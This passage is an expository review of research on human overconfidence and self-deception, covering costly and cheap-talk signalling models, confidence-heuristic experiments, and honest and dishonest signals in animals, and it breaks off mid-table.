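Ronay and colleagues argue that sexual selection made overconfidence more useful to men. Pregnancy and breastfeeding make reproduction far more demanding for women, so women became choosier about partners and men competed harder to be chosen. Competence and future wealth are also harder to observe than physical beauty, which leaves more room for exaggeration. The theory predicts exceptions, such as greater overconfidence among women about their empathy or attractiveness, where these help them compete. Ronay and colleagues also suggest that features of ancestral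 life once kept overconfidence in check, and that people in modern organisations move around more and are harder to hold to account.

Their article reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. Many of the studies it cites do find men more overconfident than women, including one in which 70% of men and 30% of women overestimated their performance at work. But upbringing could produce a similar difference, for instance if people disapprove more of boasting by women. One of the article's animal examples also shows that a body part can be a false signal without the animal needing a false belief. Some male fig wasps grow jaws 50% larger than expected for their body size. They get into fewer fights and mate more often than typical males, but suffer more injuries when they have to fight.

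### Did self-deception evolve for persuasion?

Of the three conditions, the first has the best evidence. Studies with three different designs found that an incentive to persuade raises private confidence, though the effects were modest and did not always produce overconfidence. The main evidence that private confidence persuades others is the Munich experiment with the coloured balls. None of these studies tested whether the gain exceeds the harm. Nobody had to take on a job beyond their abilities or sign a contract like Ana's. The Munich contestants could win €15 by persuading an employer, while a false private belief could lose them only part of their chance at a €3 prize.

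Even if the gain exceeded the harm, self-deception might have arisen for another reason. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade others, and that people come to believe their own case as a by-product. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for reasons to support a motion will find more reasons for it than against it, and will think the motion stronger unless she allows for her one-sided search. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters listed nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for an estimated 14% of the shift in their factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in their confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiment whether self-deception is a by-product or a strategy.

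Two other findings fit the by-product explanation well. Confidence rose even among people who only had to write an essay, so readers could not have seen or heard any nervousness. The debaters' factual beliefs were still distorted the next day, after they had debated other subjects and no longer needed the distortion. A defender of Trivers could answer that the tendency evolved among people who always met face to face and argued with the same neighbours for years, so it may not switch off when it has no use.

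People may also learn the habit during their lives. A student who notices that confident classmates do well in interviews might start to think more highly of herself before each one, even if she inherited no tendency to do so. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need evidence that the tendency is partly inherited and that it led to more surviving children in conditions like those in which humans evolved. The closest evidence that Ronay and colleagues cite is a study of 33 non-industrial societies in which men of higher status had more reproductive success. The study covered status from any source, so it does not show whether men who overrated themselves left more descendants than men who were accurate or who bluffed.

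## Why are confident claims believed if most people exaggerate?

Self-deception can help a speaker persuade others only if they treat her sincerity as a sign of ability. But when most people overrate themselves, a sincere claim is usually still too high, and listeners should learn to discount it. Suppose every builder in a town adds 20 percentage points to the share of jobs she finishes on time. A client who hears 90% will then infer 70%. The exaggeration gains the builders nothing, but a builder who stopped would be worse off, because clients who heard her true 70% would assume she finished only half her jobs on time.

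Discounting alone can't keep such claims informative. A builder can add 30 points as easily as 20, and if exaggeration did her no harm, she and her competitors would keep adding until they all claimed 100%. Clients would then learn nothing, just as Sally's employer learned nothing when both types of applicant claimed high ability. Confidence stays informative only if something stops less able people from matching the claims of abler ones.

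### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained the logic behind Sally's difficult course, arguing that a degree can signal ability even if it teaches nothing useful. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are reliable because they are handicaps. On this view, a peacock's tail indicates health because only a healthy bird could survive with it. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that many biologists took as proof of Zahavi's idea. Males in the model differ in quality, and a stronger signal burdens a high-quality male less.

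The same logic can apply to confidence if it leads people to take on hard jobs and risky bets. Suppose a reputation for ability is worth 6, and failures reduce a less able person's payoff by 4 for each unit of boldness, but an able person's by only 1. The table shows each person's net gain if a given level of boldness were enough to earn the reputation.

| Boldness required | Less able person's net gain | Able person's net gain |
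|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −6 | 3 |
| 6 | −18 | 0 |

If 1 unit of boldness were enough to be believed, less able people would copy it and gain 2, so it would soon stop indicating ability. At 1.5 units they gain nothing by copying, while able people still gain 4.5. Higher levels would also separate the two groups, but able people have no reason to take more risk than they need to.

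The signal works because the two groups lose different amounts by being bold. If everyone lost 4 per unit of boldness, able people would also gain nothing at 1.5 units. A difference in benefits can have the same effect. Suppose everyone loses 4 per unit, but the reputation is worth 6 to less able people and 12 to able people, because able people can do more with the opportunities it brings. At 1.5 units everyone loses 6, so the less able still gain nothing and the able gain 6.

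### Must an honest signal be costly?

Able people in the main example lose 1.5 to be believed, and Zahavi thought that some such loss was essential. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove that it is not. Suppose able people usually succeed at the hard jobs they attempt, so each unit of boldness raises their payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1. At 1.5 units they get 7.5, and the less able still gain nothing by copying. The signal is as reliable as before, even though able people now benefit from the boldness itself.

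The proof also covers signals that vary continuously, such as a chick's begging. Suppose a chick gets a benefit of 10z − z² from z units of food. It would like 5 units, but its parent does best by giving a chick in that condition only 3. Suppose also that begging lowers the chick's payoff by 4 for each unit it requests above 3 and raises it by 4 for each unit below. The chick's payoff is then 21 if it begs for 3 units, 24 − 4 = 20 if it begs for 4, and 16 + 4 = 20 if it begs for 2. Honest begging is best, and it carries no penalty. Adding or subtracting 2 at every level of begging would change the chick's payoff but not its choice.

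In general, let B(z) be the benefit of receiving z, and let T(z) be the effect of the signal itself on fitness. The sum B + T must peak at the honest request, where the slopes of B and T cancel. T can take any value there, so the signal may lower an honest signaller's fitness, raise it or leave it unchanged. Számadó and colleagues conclude that signals stay honest because of the fitness that cheaters would lose. They argue that Grafen's honest signals reduced fitness only because he also assumed that stronger signals always reduce it more and that the lowest-quality males send no signal and lose nothing.

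Even the peacock is a poor example of a handicap. According to research that Számadó and colleagues cite, the train does not hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a signal is reliable by measuring how much it harms its honest users. They need to know what a weaker individual would lose by copying it.

### Overconfidence as a signal of ability

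Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, apply signalling theory to self-belief. Trivers thought that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, whereas Dawson and de Meza argue that self-deception helps to inform others. Their theory rests on two conditions:

- The bad decisions that come from high self-belief do less harm to abler people.
- A reputation for ability benefits abler people more.

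*Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026) illustrates the conditions with the example of driving. A complete novice who has total faith in his driving is very likely to crash, much more so than a near-expert who is equally confident. Self-belief also gives people opportunities, but ability determines how far they go after that.

An example shows how such conditions could make most people overconfident while keeping confidence informative. Suppose people have an ability of 1, 2 or 3, and each level of reputation adds 4 to a person's payoff. People with an inflated self-image make bad decisions, which lower their payoff by the square of the exaggeration. Someone of ability 1 who thinks he is a 3 loses 4, while someone of ability 2 who thinks the same loses only 1.

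| True ability | Self-belief | Overconfidence | Ability that listeners infer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 1.24 | 3 | 10.5 |

If a person of ability 1 had a self-belief of 3, listeners would take him for a 2. He would gain 4 from this but lose 4 through bad decisions, leaving him no better off. A person of ability 2 similarly gains nothing from a self-belief of 4.24, because his reputation would be worth 4 more but his losses would rise from 1 to 5. Listeners correctly discount a self-belief of 3 to an ability of 2. But they would also take a person of ability 3 for a 2 if she saw herself accurately, and she would get 8 instead of 10.5. De Meza explains in a University of Bath announcement that listeners discount self-belief but underestimate anyone who is not overconfident.

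Inflated self-belief could be a reliable signal even if it benefited able people directly, as long as it would harm less able people enough. The announcement's further suggestion that overconfidence persists because of its costs is therefore too strong, as the work of Számadó and colleagues shows.

Overconfidence can reveal ability only if it varies with ability, even if it is "hardwired", as Dawson and de Meza describe it. It can vary this way without people consciously knowing how able they are. For example, early successes could raise the self-belief of more able children, much as good health might let a male animal grow a larger ornament.

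A more serious difficulty is that a bluffer can display confidence without acting on it. In the two-type example, a less able person who sincerely adopted 1.5 units of boldness would lose 6 through bad decisions. If he only talked boldly and remained careful in private, he would avoid that loss. Even if listeners detected the bluff two times in three, he would gain 2 on average, unless they also punished him. The theory therefore still depends on Trivers's assumption that bluffs are less convincing than sincere claims. The Munich experiment gives that assumption only weak support, since employers rated sincere claims slightly higher than bluffs.

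### Are abler people more overconfident?

In the three-level example, overconfidence rises with ability. A 1999 study by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger seems to show the opposite. People estimated how well they had done on tests of humour, grammar or logical reasoning, and the lowest scorers overestimated themselves most.

Dawson and de Meza argue that luck produces much of this pattern. Suppose everyone can answer 5 questions out of 10 and expects to, but luck adds or subtracts 2. People who score 3 seem overconfident and people who score 7 seem underconfident, although they all judged their ability correctly. Grouping people by their expectations removes this illusion but can create the opposite pattern. If everyone scores 5 but guesses 4 or 6 at random, those who guess 6 look overconfident.

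Dawson and de Meza therefore used a method that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions. They applied it to data on several thousand people from a replication of the original experiments. People with high expectations did better on the tests and were also more overconfident. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes this as reversing the usual claim about ability and overconfidence.

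Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, studied students' predictions of their exam grades and used their other grades to correct for luck in the exam. With this correction, unlike the previous one, less skilled students were still more overconfident, though the relationship was weaker than the usual comparison suggests. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the task or the statistical method.

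If abler people are more overconfident, signalling may not be the reason. Years of praise could have inflated their opinions of themselves. The theory's central assumption is that overconfidence does more harm to less able people, and test scores and predictions can't show whether this is true.

Evidence on how listeners respond is also mixed. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. The underrating fits Dawson and de Meza's claim that modesty is a disadvantage. The overrating suggests that observers do not discount confident claims enough. However, even an observer who discounts correctly on average will overrate someone unusually confident for their ability.

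Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Reflective thinking made no such difference when the situation was highly certain. Being very sure about something unpredictable may show that an adviser has not understood the problem.

### Loss aversion as a hidden brake

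Dawson and de Meza argue that overconfidence evolved together with loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that would win her £150 or lose her £100, although such bets would make her richer on average. In their account, this caution reduces the damage from overconfidence while remaining hidden from listeners, which would explain why people have both traits even though they seem to work against each other.

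If caution prevented all the damage from overconfidence, anyone could be confident without harm, and confidence would no longer indicate ability. Dawson and de Meza think caution has not done this because people would need a different, precise amount of it in every situation, from courtship to trading. People also gain nothing by showing that they are timid, so they can talk boldly and act carefully.

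The two-type example shows how such a brake could spread and why its benefit might not last. Suppose hidden caution halves the loss from each unit of boldness, to 2 for the less able and 0.5 for the able. If only one able person has this caution, she loses 0.75 instead of 1.5 on 1.5 units of boldness. But a less able person with the same caution could copy her, lose 3 and still have a net gain of 3. Once caution is common, able people need 3 units to distinguish themselves, so they lose 1.5 again. They benefit in the long run only if caution reduces their losses by a larger proportion than it reduces those of the less able.

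Dawson and de Meza also claim that people do better with this combination of biases than without it. In the example, however, people do worse on average. If half the population is able and nobody signals, listeners give everyone an even chance of being able, which we can value at 3. With signalling, the able get 4.5 and the less able get nothing, for an average of 2.25. If more than three quarters of people were able, even the able would do better without signalling. The claim could still hold if recognising able people raised total output by putting them in jobs where they achieve more, a benefit that the example leaves out.

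The theory also requires loss aversion to be widespread, but *The attention–aversion gap* (Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues) points to growing evidence against the assumption that it is a basic and general feature of human behaviour.

### Can signalling explain the sex difference?

Dawson says in the University of Bath announcement that the theory explains why men tend to be more overconfident than women. Like Ronay and colleagues, he starts from the idea that women looked for qualities in a partner that are hard to see, but he adds that overconfidence became a credible way for men to signal them.

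Signalling theory predicts more boldness where a reputation for ability is worth more. If that reputation were worth 12 to men instead of 6, less able men would be willing to copy up to 3 units of boldness, so able men would need 3 units to stand out. But the prediction would be the same if the extra reward came from employers rather than partners, so we cannot conclude from the sex difference that mating was the cause.

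An experiment reported in *Men vs women* (Bennett, 2026) raises a further doubt about whether men's extra confidence is informative. Participants solved 36 visual puzzles and bet on their answers. Women beat men when the stakes were highest because they were confident only when they were right, so their confidence was the better guide to whether an answer was correct. Confidence in a particular answer may differ from confidence in one's general ability, so the result does not directly contradict Dawson and de Meza.

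In *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025) present a model in which overconfidence makes promotion a less reliable sign of ability. Overconfident workers try harder, which helps them learn on the job. They win promotion more often and earn more, but those who are promoted have lower expected ability than other promoted workers. Men could therefore gain from being more overconfident even if it were not a sign of greater talent.

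### Exaggeration that rivals cannot ignore

Exaggeration can survive even when it harms weak and strong individuals equally, if rivals cannot tell it apart from something true. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) models males that compete for a mate in three stages. They display from a distance, then make light physical contact, and finally fight. A contest moves to the next stage only if both males want it to.

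Each male has a body size B and a signal of size S. In one version of the model, the signal is a weapon, such as an antler, and both his apparent and his real strength equal (1 + S)B. In the other, the signal is only for show, like raised fur, so his apparent strength is still (1 + S)B but his real strength is B. Growing a signal of a given size is the same burden for every male.

Suppose two males have body sizes of 2 and 1.5, and each has a false signal of 0.5, which raises his apparent strength by half. They appear to have strengths of 3 and 2.25, so the larger male still looks a third stronger. If he alone had no false signal, his apparent strength would be 2, and he would look weaker than a rival he would probably beat. Rivals cannot ignore the exaggeration because they see only the overall impression, which also reflects real size.

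In a model by Dashtbali and colleagues, honest and dishonest signals both evolved to a stable size, far larger than would be best without contests. Honest signals grew larger than dishonest ones because they also help to win fights. The two kinds were studied in separate populations, so the model does not show that honest and dishonest signallers can coexist.

Dishonest signals grew largest when defeat did moderate harm. If defeat does little harm, males that make contact always fight, and a small increase in harm makes them less willing to make contact. More contests then end at the display stage, where false signals are useful. If defeat does great harm, males often withdraw after contact without fighting. Contact is then safer, so more males risk it and discover each other's real strength.

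Several animals exaggerate reliable cues in this way. Some male fiddler crabs replace a lost claw with a lighter one that looks similar but is a poorer weapon. Female dance flies have inflatable pouches that make their abdomens look larger. Males bring food to large females because size is linked to fertility, and they would lose useful information if they ignored size. Human confidence could remain persuasive for the same reason if it reflects both real competence and an inflated self-image, and listeners cannot tell how much comes from each.

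### Truck drivers who overrated their rank

People also differ in how much they care about impressing others, which can keep claims informative even when many are exaggerated. Suppose 20 people in 100 are highly able and say so. Of the other 80, half care enough about impressing others to make the same claim, and half report their ability truthfully. Sixty people then claim to be highly able, and 20 of them are. A listener who knows this should raise her estimate of the chance that a speaker is highly able from 20% to 33% when she hears the claim, so exaggerating still brings some benefit.

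In *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (2010), Burks, Carpenter and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind and test it against two others. They gave a numeracy test to 1,063 trainee truck drivers at a school in the American Midwest, and a standard intelligence test to 1,016 of them. Before and after each test, the trainees guessed which fifth of their group their score would fall in, earning $2 for each correct guess. Well over 60% placed themselves in the top two fifths.

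Noisy self-knowledge could produce that result, as it did among the new drivers. But if the trainees had reasoned correctly from imperfect information and answered truthfully, those who placed themselves in a given fifth would have come from that fifth more often than from any other. In the numeracy test, 18% of trainees who were really in the middle fifth placed themselves in that fifth, compared with 40% of those who were really in the bottom fifth. Burks and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a fit this poor to the prediction at most 0.5% of the time on either test.

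Trainees who rated themselves highly were more willing to learn their results, which counts against another possible explanation, that people protect a flattering self-image by avoiding information that might damage it. Among trainees who performed equally well, those who placed themselves one quintile higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to ask for their intelligence test results and almost 6 points more likely to ask for their numeracy results.

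The personality results fitted the social explanation better. Among trainees who scored above the median for "social potency", a measure of how much people like to dominate, 55% thought they were in the top fifth on the intelligence test, compared with 33% of the others. The true share was 20% in both groups. A general liking for company made no such difference, and people who were more sensitive to stress rated themselves lower.

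This evidence is only a correlation, and dominant people may think highly of themselves for reasons unrelated to an audience. The trainees knew that their employer would not see their individual answers, and exaggerating reduced their chance of winning $2. If they were trying to impress someone, they may have done so from habit. Burks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether trainees deceived themselves or lied. Since 89% of the sample were men, the study provides little evidence about women.

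The trainees' answers show how a listener could use inflated claims. Trainees who placed themselves in the middle fifth for numeracy were more than twice as likely to be in the bottom fifth as in the middle. A manager who knew this pattern could treat a claim to be average as a sign of a low score, since taking it literally would usually mean overrating the trainee.

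## When are confidence reports honest although they cost nothing?

Taking a difficult course or a risky job can prove ability because less able people would lose by attempting it. Most confidence reports don't work this way, since anyone can say "I'm 90% sure". They can still be informative if the speaker would suffer from misleading the listener, as a job applicant would if exaggeration got her a job she hated. How much they convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

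### How much can a biased speaker convey?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener whose interests only partly match. The speaker has private information and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In the case of confidence, the private information is the speaker's true chance of being right, p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The listener forms an estimate of p, called y, and his loss is (y − p)², so he wants to be accurate. The speaker's loss is (y − p − b)², where b is the amount by which she wants him to overestimate p, and both of them know b. If b is 0.1 and she has a 50% chance of being right, she wants him to estimate 60%.

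Exact reports can't be honest here because the speaker, like the exaggerating builders, could always exaggerate more to offset the listener's discount. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument doesn't rule out broad messages. If the listener distinguishes only a few of them, the smallest exaggeration available may be bigger than the speaker wants.

Suppose that speakers say "low" when their chance of being right is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The listener's best estimate is then 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. The table shows that no speaker with b = 0.1 has a reason to lie.

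| True chance | Estimate the speaker wants | Distance from 0.15 ("low") | Distance from 0.65 ("high") | Best message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | low |
| 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 | low |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | either |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | high |

A speaker on the dividing line, d, must find the two messages equally good. The estimate she wants, d + b, must therefore be midway between d/2 and (1 + d)/2, which gives d = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3. With b = 0.25, it falls to 0, so no speaker says "low", and the listener learns nothing and always estimates 50%.

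The same reasoning shows how many messages are possible. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, three ranges would not fit on the scale from 0 to 1, because the second and third would have to be 0.4 and 0.8 wider than the first. A smaller bias leaves room for more messages. In the next table, the typical error is the square root of the listener's average loss.

| Speaker's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Listener's typical error |
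|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of such models, speakers in effect report only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in their proof that these equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof.

The speaker's bias hurts her too. With b = 0.1, her average loss is 0.041 when two messages remain in use. It would be 0.093 if the listener ignored her, but only 0.01 if she could bind herself to report her exact chance. She would therefore choose to bind herself before learning how strong her evidence is, because once she knows, she is tempted to exaggerate.

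The wording of the messages makes no difference. If everyone with more than a 30% chance of being right said "I'm 95% sure", listeners would learn that such claims are right 65% of the time. The claims would be badly calibrated at face value, but they would not mislead listeners. Speakers who really are 95% sure lose most, because listeners can't tell them apart from speakers whose chance is 35%.

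These results set an upper limit on what cheap talk can convey. Even when the speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, the model also has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker talks at random. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the words' usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

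### The confidence heuristic

In 1995, Thomas and McFadyen published a theory of the case in which interests coincide but one person knows more than the other. They called it the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, describe its two assumptions:

1. People express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, which depends on the strength of their information.
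2. Listeners find a claim more persuasive when the speaker expresses it more confidently.

Thomas and McFadyen proved that people who behave this way and all want the same outcome reliably settle on the best joint choice. They thought of the first assumption as a social norm, which most people must follow for the heuristic to work. They expected the heuristic to matter most when people cannot pass on their evidence directly, as when someone recognises a face but cannot explain why.

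The two walkers at the fork show why common interest removes the temptation to exaggerate. They took the correct road 73% of the time when both reported honestly, but only 27% of the time when the second walker, who was 60% sure, claimed 90%. Suppose each gets 40p if both take the correct road, 20p if both take the wrong one, and nothing if they separate. Each earns an average of 34.5p if both are honest and 25.5p if the second walker exaggerates. Exaggerating loses her 9p on average, so she will do it only if getting her own way is worth more than that to her. Buyers know that a used-car dealer has much more to gain by sounding sure.

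The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, an article about the 2018 experiments, says the proof shows that people who follow the heuristic "will end up believing the right answers". This holds only if people's confidence is well calibrated as well as honestly reported. If the second walker sincerely felt 90% sure on evidence that justified only 60%, the pair would take the wrong road just as often as if she had bluffed.

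### Experiments with common interests

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of students in three experiments. On each main trial, one student had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and they swapped roles during the session. They could talk but not see each other's evidence. The payments were the same as in the walkers' example.

In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. In each pair, one student had a computer-generated likeness that closely resembled a suspect, and the other had a likeness that resembled none of them. In a separate test without discussion, people with the good likeness chose the right face 73% of the time, compared with 7% for people with the poor one. After a discussion of up to two minutes, the figures for the paired students were 66% and 60%.

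In the second experiment, 41 pairs of students did an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The answer was fairly clear for one student, but the other's target was midway between the two shapes. Working alone, people were right 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. Without talking, both members of a pair would therefore have been right on about 48% of trials. With discussion, both chose the answer that the strong evidence favoured on 86% of trials.

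In the third experiment, 39 pairs did the same task either face to face or by instant messaging. The heuristic worked about equally well in both conditions, so people did not need to see or hear their partners to tell who knew more. A useful clue was who suggested an answer first. Students went first on 73% of trials when they had strong evidence and on 27% when they had weak evidence.

| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, with or without messaging |
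|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with strong evidence (out of 100) | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence | 57 | 68 | 71 |
| Effect of evidence on confidence (partial eta squared) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Better-informed student's view prevailed | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Less-informed student's view prevailed | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Effect of evidence on persuasion (partial eta squared) | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

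Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. By the usual standards, all these effects are large.

In the experiments, the better-informed person usually prevailed when interests coincided, but it is less clear whether confidence was the reason. The researchers varied the students' evidence but did not separately vary their confidence. Students rated their confidence only after the discussion, when winning their partner over might have raised it. In the face task, they also compared details such as ears and hairstyles, so some may have persuaded their partners by argument. The third experiment also revealed a weakness in the heuristic, because dominant people were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak.

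### When the better-informed player gains by misleading

In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) gave 55 pairs the same kind of shape task but set the partners' interests against each other, in a game called Deadlock. The table shows a player's payoff in pounds, although the researchers paid only two randomly chosen participants, for one decision each.

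| | Other player is right | Other player is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Player is right | 30 | 60 |
| Player is wrong | 0 or 10 | 20 |

A player who knew the answer got £30 more if the other player got it wrong. If all players had been selfish and had known this, nothing they said about the shapes would have been believable. Liars also ran little risk, because players received no feedback on their answers.

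Players were much more honest than this. When they had strong evidence, they wrote down the right answer on 97% of trials, and the last answer they gave aloud was right on 91%. But their partners chose the right answer on only 74% of trials, 23 points below the players' written answers. In the earlier shape experiments, this gap could not have exceeded about 6 points, because pairs disagreed on only about 6% of trials. The players still knew when they had good evidence, since it affected their private confidence at least as strongly as before (averages of 87 and 73, partial eta squared of 0.64), but they were less successful in passing it on.

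The next table shows what happened after the better-informed player's four main strategies.

| Better-informed player's strategy | Share of trials | Partner chose the right answer | Average payoff to the better-informed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the right answer first and kept to it | 62% | 80% | £36.00 |
| Let the partner go first, then gave the right answer | 26% | 78% | £36.70 |
| Let the partner go first, then gave the wrong answer | 3% | 26% | £52.10 |
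| Suggested the wrong answer first and kept to it | 4% | 19% | £54.20 |

Mistrust caused more mistakes than lying did, since about 70% of the less-informed players' mistakes came after their partner had told them the truth. Nobody had told these players who had the better evidence, but they would have been right 91% of the time if they had always adopted their partner's last answer.

Pulford and colleagues conclude that players tried to deceive on a substantial minority of trials, mainly by withholding the right answer at the start to seem less sure of it, but their figures give only limited support for this. Players who held back and then told the truth misled their partners hardly more often than those who spoke up at once. Better-informed players held back on 31% of trials, but in the third experiment with common interests they also let their partner go first on 27%, when they had nothing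 to gain by it. Much of the withholding may have been ordinary hesitation, though some was probably deliberate, since players who scored higher on a test of concern for others held back less.

*Self-confidence and strategic behavior* provides clearer evidence of strategic misreporting. It studied two-player tournaments won by the higher score. Players usually chose to compete when their stated confidence was higher than their opponent's, and rarely did when it was lower. Men overstated their confidence when they benefited from deterring an opponent. Both men and women understated theirs when they benefited from luring an opponent into competing. A conflict of interest can therefore distort confidence reports in either direction.

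### How persuasive is stated certainty alone?

In the experiments with pairs, confident speakers usually knew more, so to measure the effect of sounding certain, researchers have to vary only what the speaker says. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,018 participants in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers collected the data.

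In a 2010 experiment by Karmarkar and Tormala, participants read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who sounded either certain or uncertain. Certainty made non-experts more persuasive, but experts were more persuasive when they expressed doubt. A replication found no sign of this reversal. Certainty raised persuasion by 0.28 standard deviations for experts and by 0.10 for non-experts, though the effect for non-experts was not distinguishable from zero. The overall effect was 0.18, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.36, which means that the average reader of a recommendation that sounded certain was more persuaded than about 57% of those who read one that sounded uncertain. An extension of the experiment that accounted for the reasons reviewers gave for being certain or unsure found an effect of 0.25.

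The equivalent figure in the second experiment by Pulford and colleagues was 3.9 standard deviations, but that compares how often students prevailed with strong evidence and with weak evidence. It therefore includes the effects of real knowledge and of a discussion in which partners could ask how sure the other was. The less-informed students were also close to guessing, and *Own and others’ confidence in social information use* found that people respond most to others' confidence when their own is low. The replication is the better guide to what a bluffer can gain from a written claim, and the gain is small. It may be larger when listeners can't check a speaker's record, since Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that people fall back on confidence when feedback on accuracy is unavailable or costly.

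### Honest senders and sceptical receivers in animal groups

Animals in groups also pool information, such as when deciding where to move or whether a predator is near. Marshall, Brown and Radford (2017), in *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, argue that such groups would decide better if they gave more weight to members who were more likely to be right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and members judge independently, the best weight for a member with accuracy a is proportional to ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of its odds of being right.

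Suppose one member of a group is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the group should follow the first member even when both of the others disagree. It will then be right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under a simple majority vote. Outvoting the first member would take six members with 60% accuracy. Weighting helps most in small groups whose members are poorly informed on average and differ widely in accuracy.

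Either the senders or the receivers can apply these weights. Each sender can signal how much its own vote should count, perhaps by calling more insistently when it is surer, or the receivers can judge how reliable each sender is. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but a sender can exploit the first by exaggerating. Fork-tailed drongos, which are African birds, mimic alarm calls to scare other species away from food and then steal it. Tufted capuchin monkeys use false alarms in the same way against members of their own species.

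Kinship can remove the incentive to give a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm raises the caller's fitness by 2 units and reduces the fitness of the rest of the group by 5 units in total. If the others are unrelated to the caller, selection favours the false alarm. If they are all full siblings, who share half their genes by descent, their loss counts for half as much as the caller's own, so the net effect is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and selection favours honesty. Among cousins, with a relatedness of one eighth, the net effect is about 1.4 and selection still favours lying. Higher relatedness therefore works like a smaller bias in Crawford and Sobel's model, because it brings the interests of sender and receiver closer.

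Marshall, Brown and Radford predict that senders will report their confidence honestly in closely related groups, such as colonies of social insects. In unrelated groups, they expect animals to pay less attention to signalled confidence and to judge the reliability of their groupmates for themselves. Animals could use hesitation to judge reliability, because others can see how long an animal takes to decide, and when the quality of evidence varies, slow decisions are more likely to be wrong. The students in the shape experiments may have used the same clue when they deferred to whoever suggested an answer first.

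Some animals respond differently to alarm calls from reliable and unreliable callers. Experiments suggest that young Richardson's ground squirrels do, but meerkats, in at least some cases, do not. Marshall, Brown and Radford suggest that animals may not have time for fine judgements when a predator is attacking. Ignoring a real alarm is also worse than fleeing from a false one, as it was for the animal that saw a possible snake, so alarm calls can remain effective even when callers exaggerate a great deal.

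The authors expect more careful weighting in slower decisions, such as where to forage next or how long to keep watch. Researchers could test this by playing recorded calls from reliable and unreliable group members. When the article appeared, nobody had shown that weighting shifts from senders to receivers as relatedness falls. Reliable callers would be evidence for this predicted shift only if researchers also measured how much the callers could gain by lying, because unrelated animals may also be honest when they all face the same predator.

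## What makes people pay for claiming too much confidence?

A speaker who would gain by misleading listeners may still report her confidence honestly if exaggeration could damage her reputation. Sally, the job applicant, had reason to tell the truth when her employer caught and punished enough false claims. Exaggerated confidence is harder to catch than a false claim about ability. If Ana says she is 90% sure of finishing on time when she believes the chance is 70%, she will still usually finish on time, and her client will have no complaint. Listeners can punish such a speaker only when her prediction turns out to be wrong and somebody notices.

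### The checking condition

Suppose exaggeration brings a gain g. Let e be the chance that the claim is wrong, q the chance that someone checks it, and L the credibility that the speaker loses if a check shows she was wrong. Exaggeration then pays when

g > e × q × L

If exaggerating gains a speaker 2, the claim has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and being caught in an error loses the speaker 20, the expected penalty is 8q, where q is the chance that listeners check the claim. The speaker therefore benefits from exaggerating only if listeners check fewer than one claim in four. The next table shows how this limit depends on the speaker's reliability.

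| Chance that the claim is wrong | Exaggeration pays if listeners check fewer than |
|---|---|
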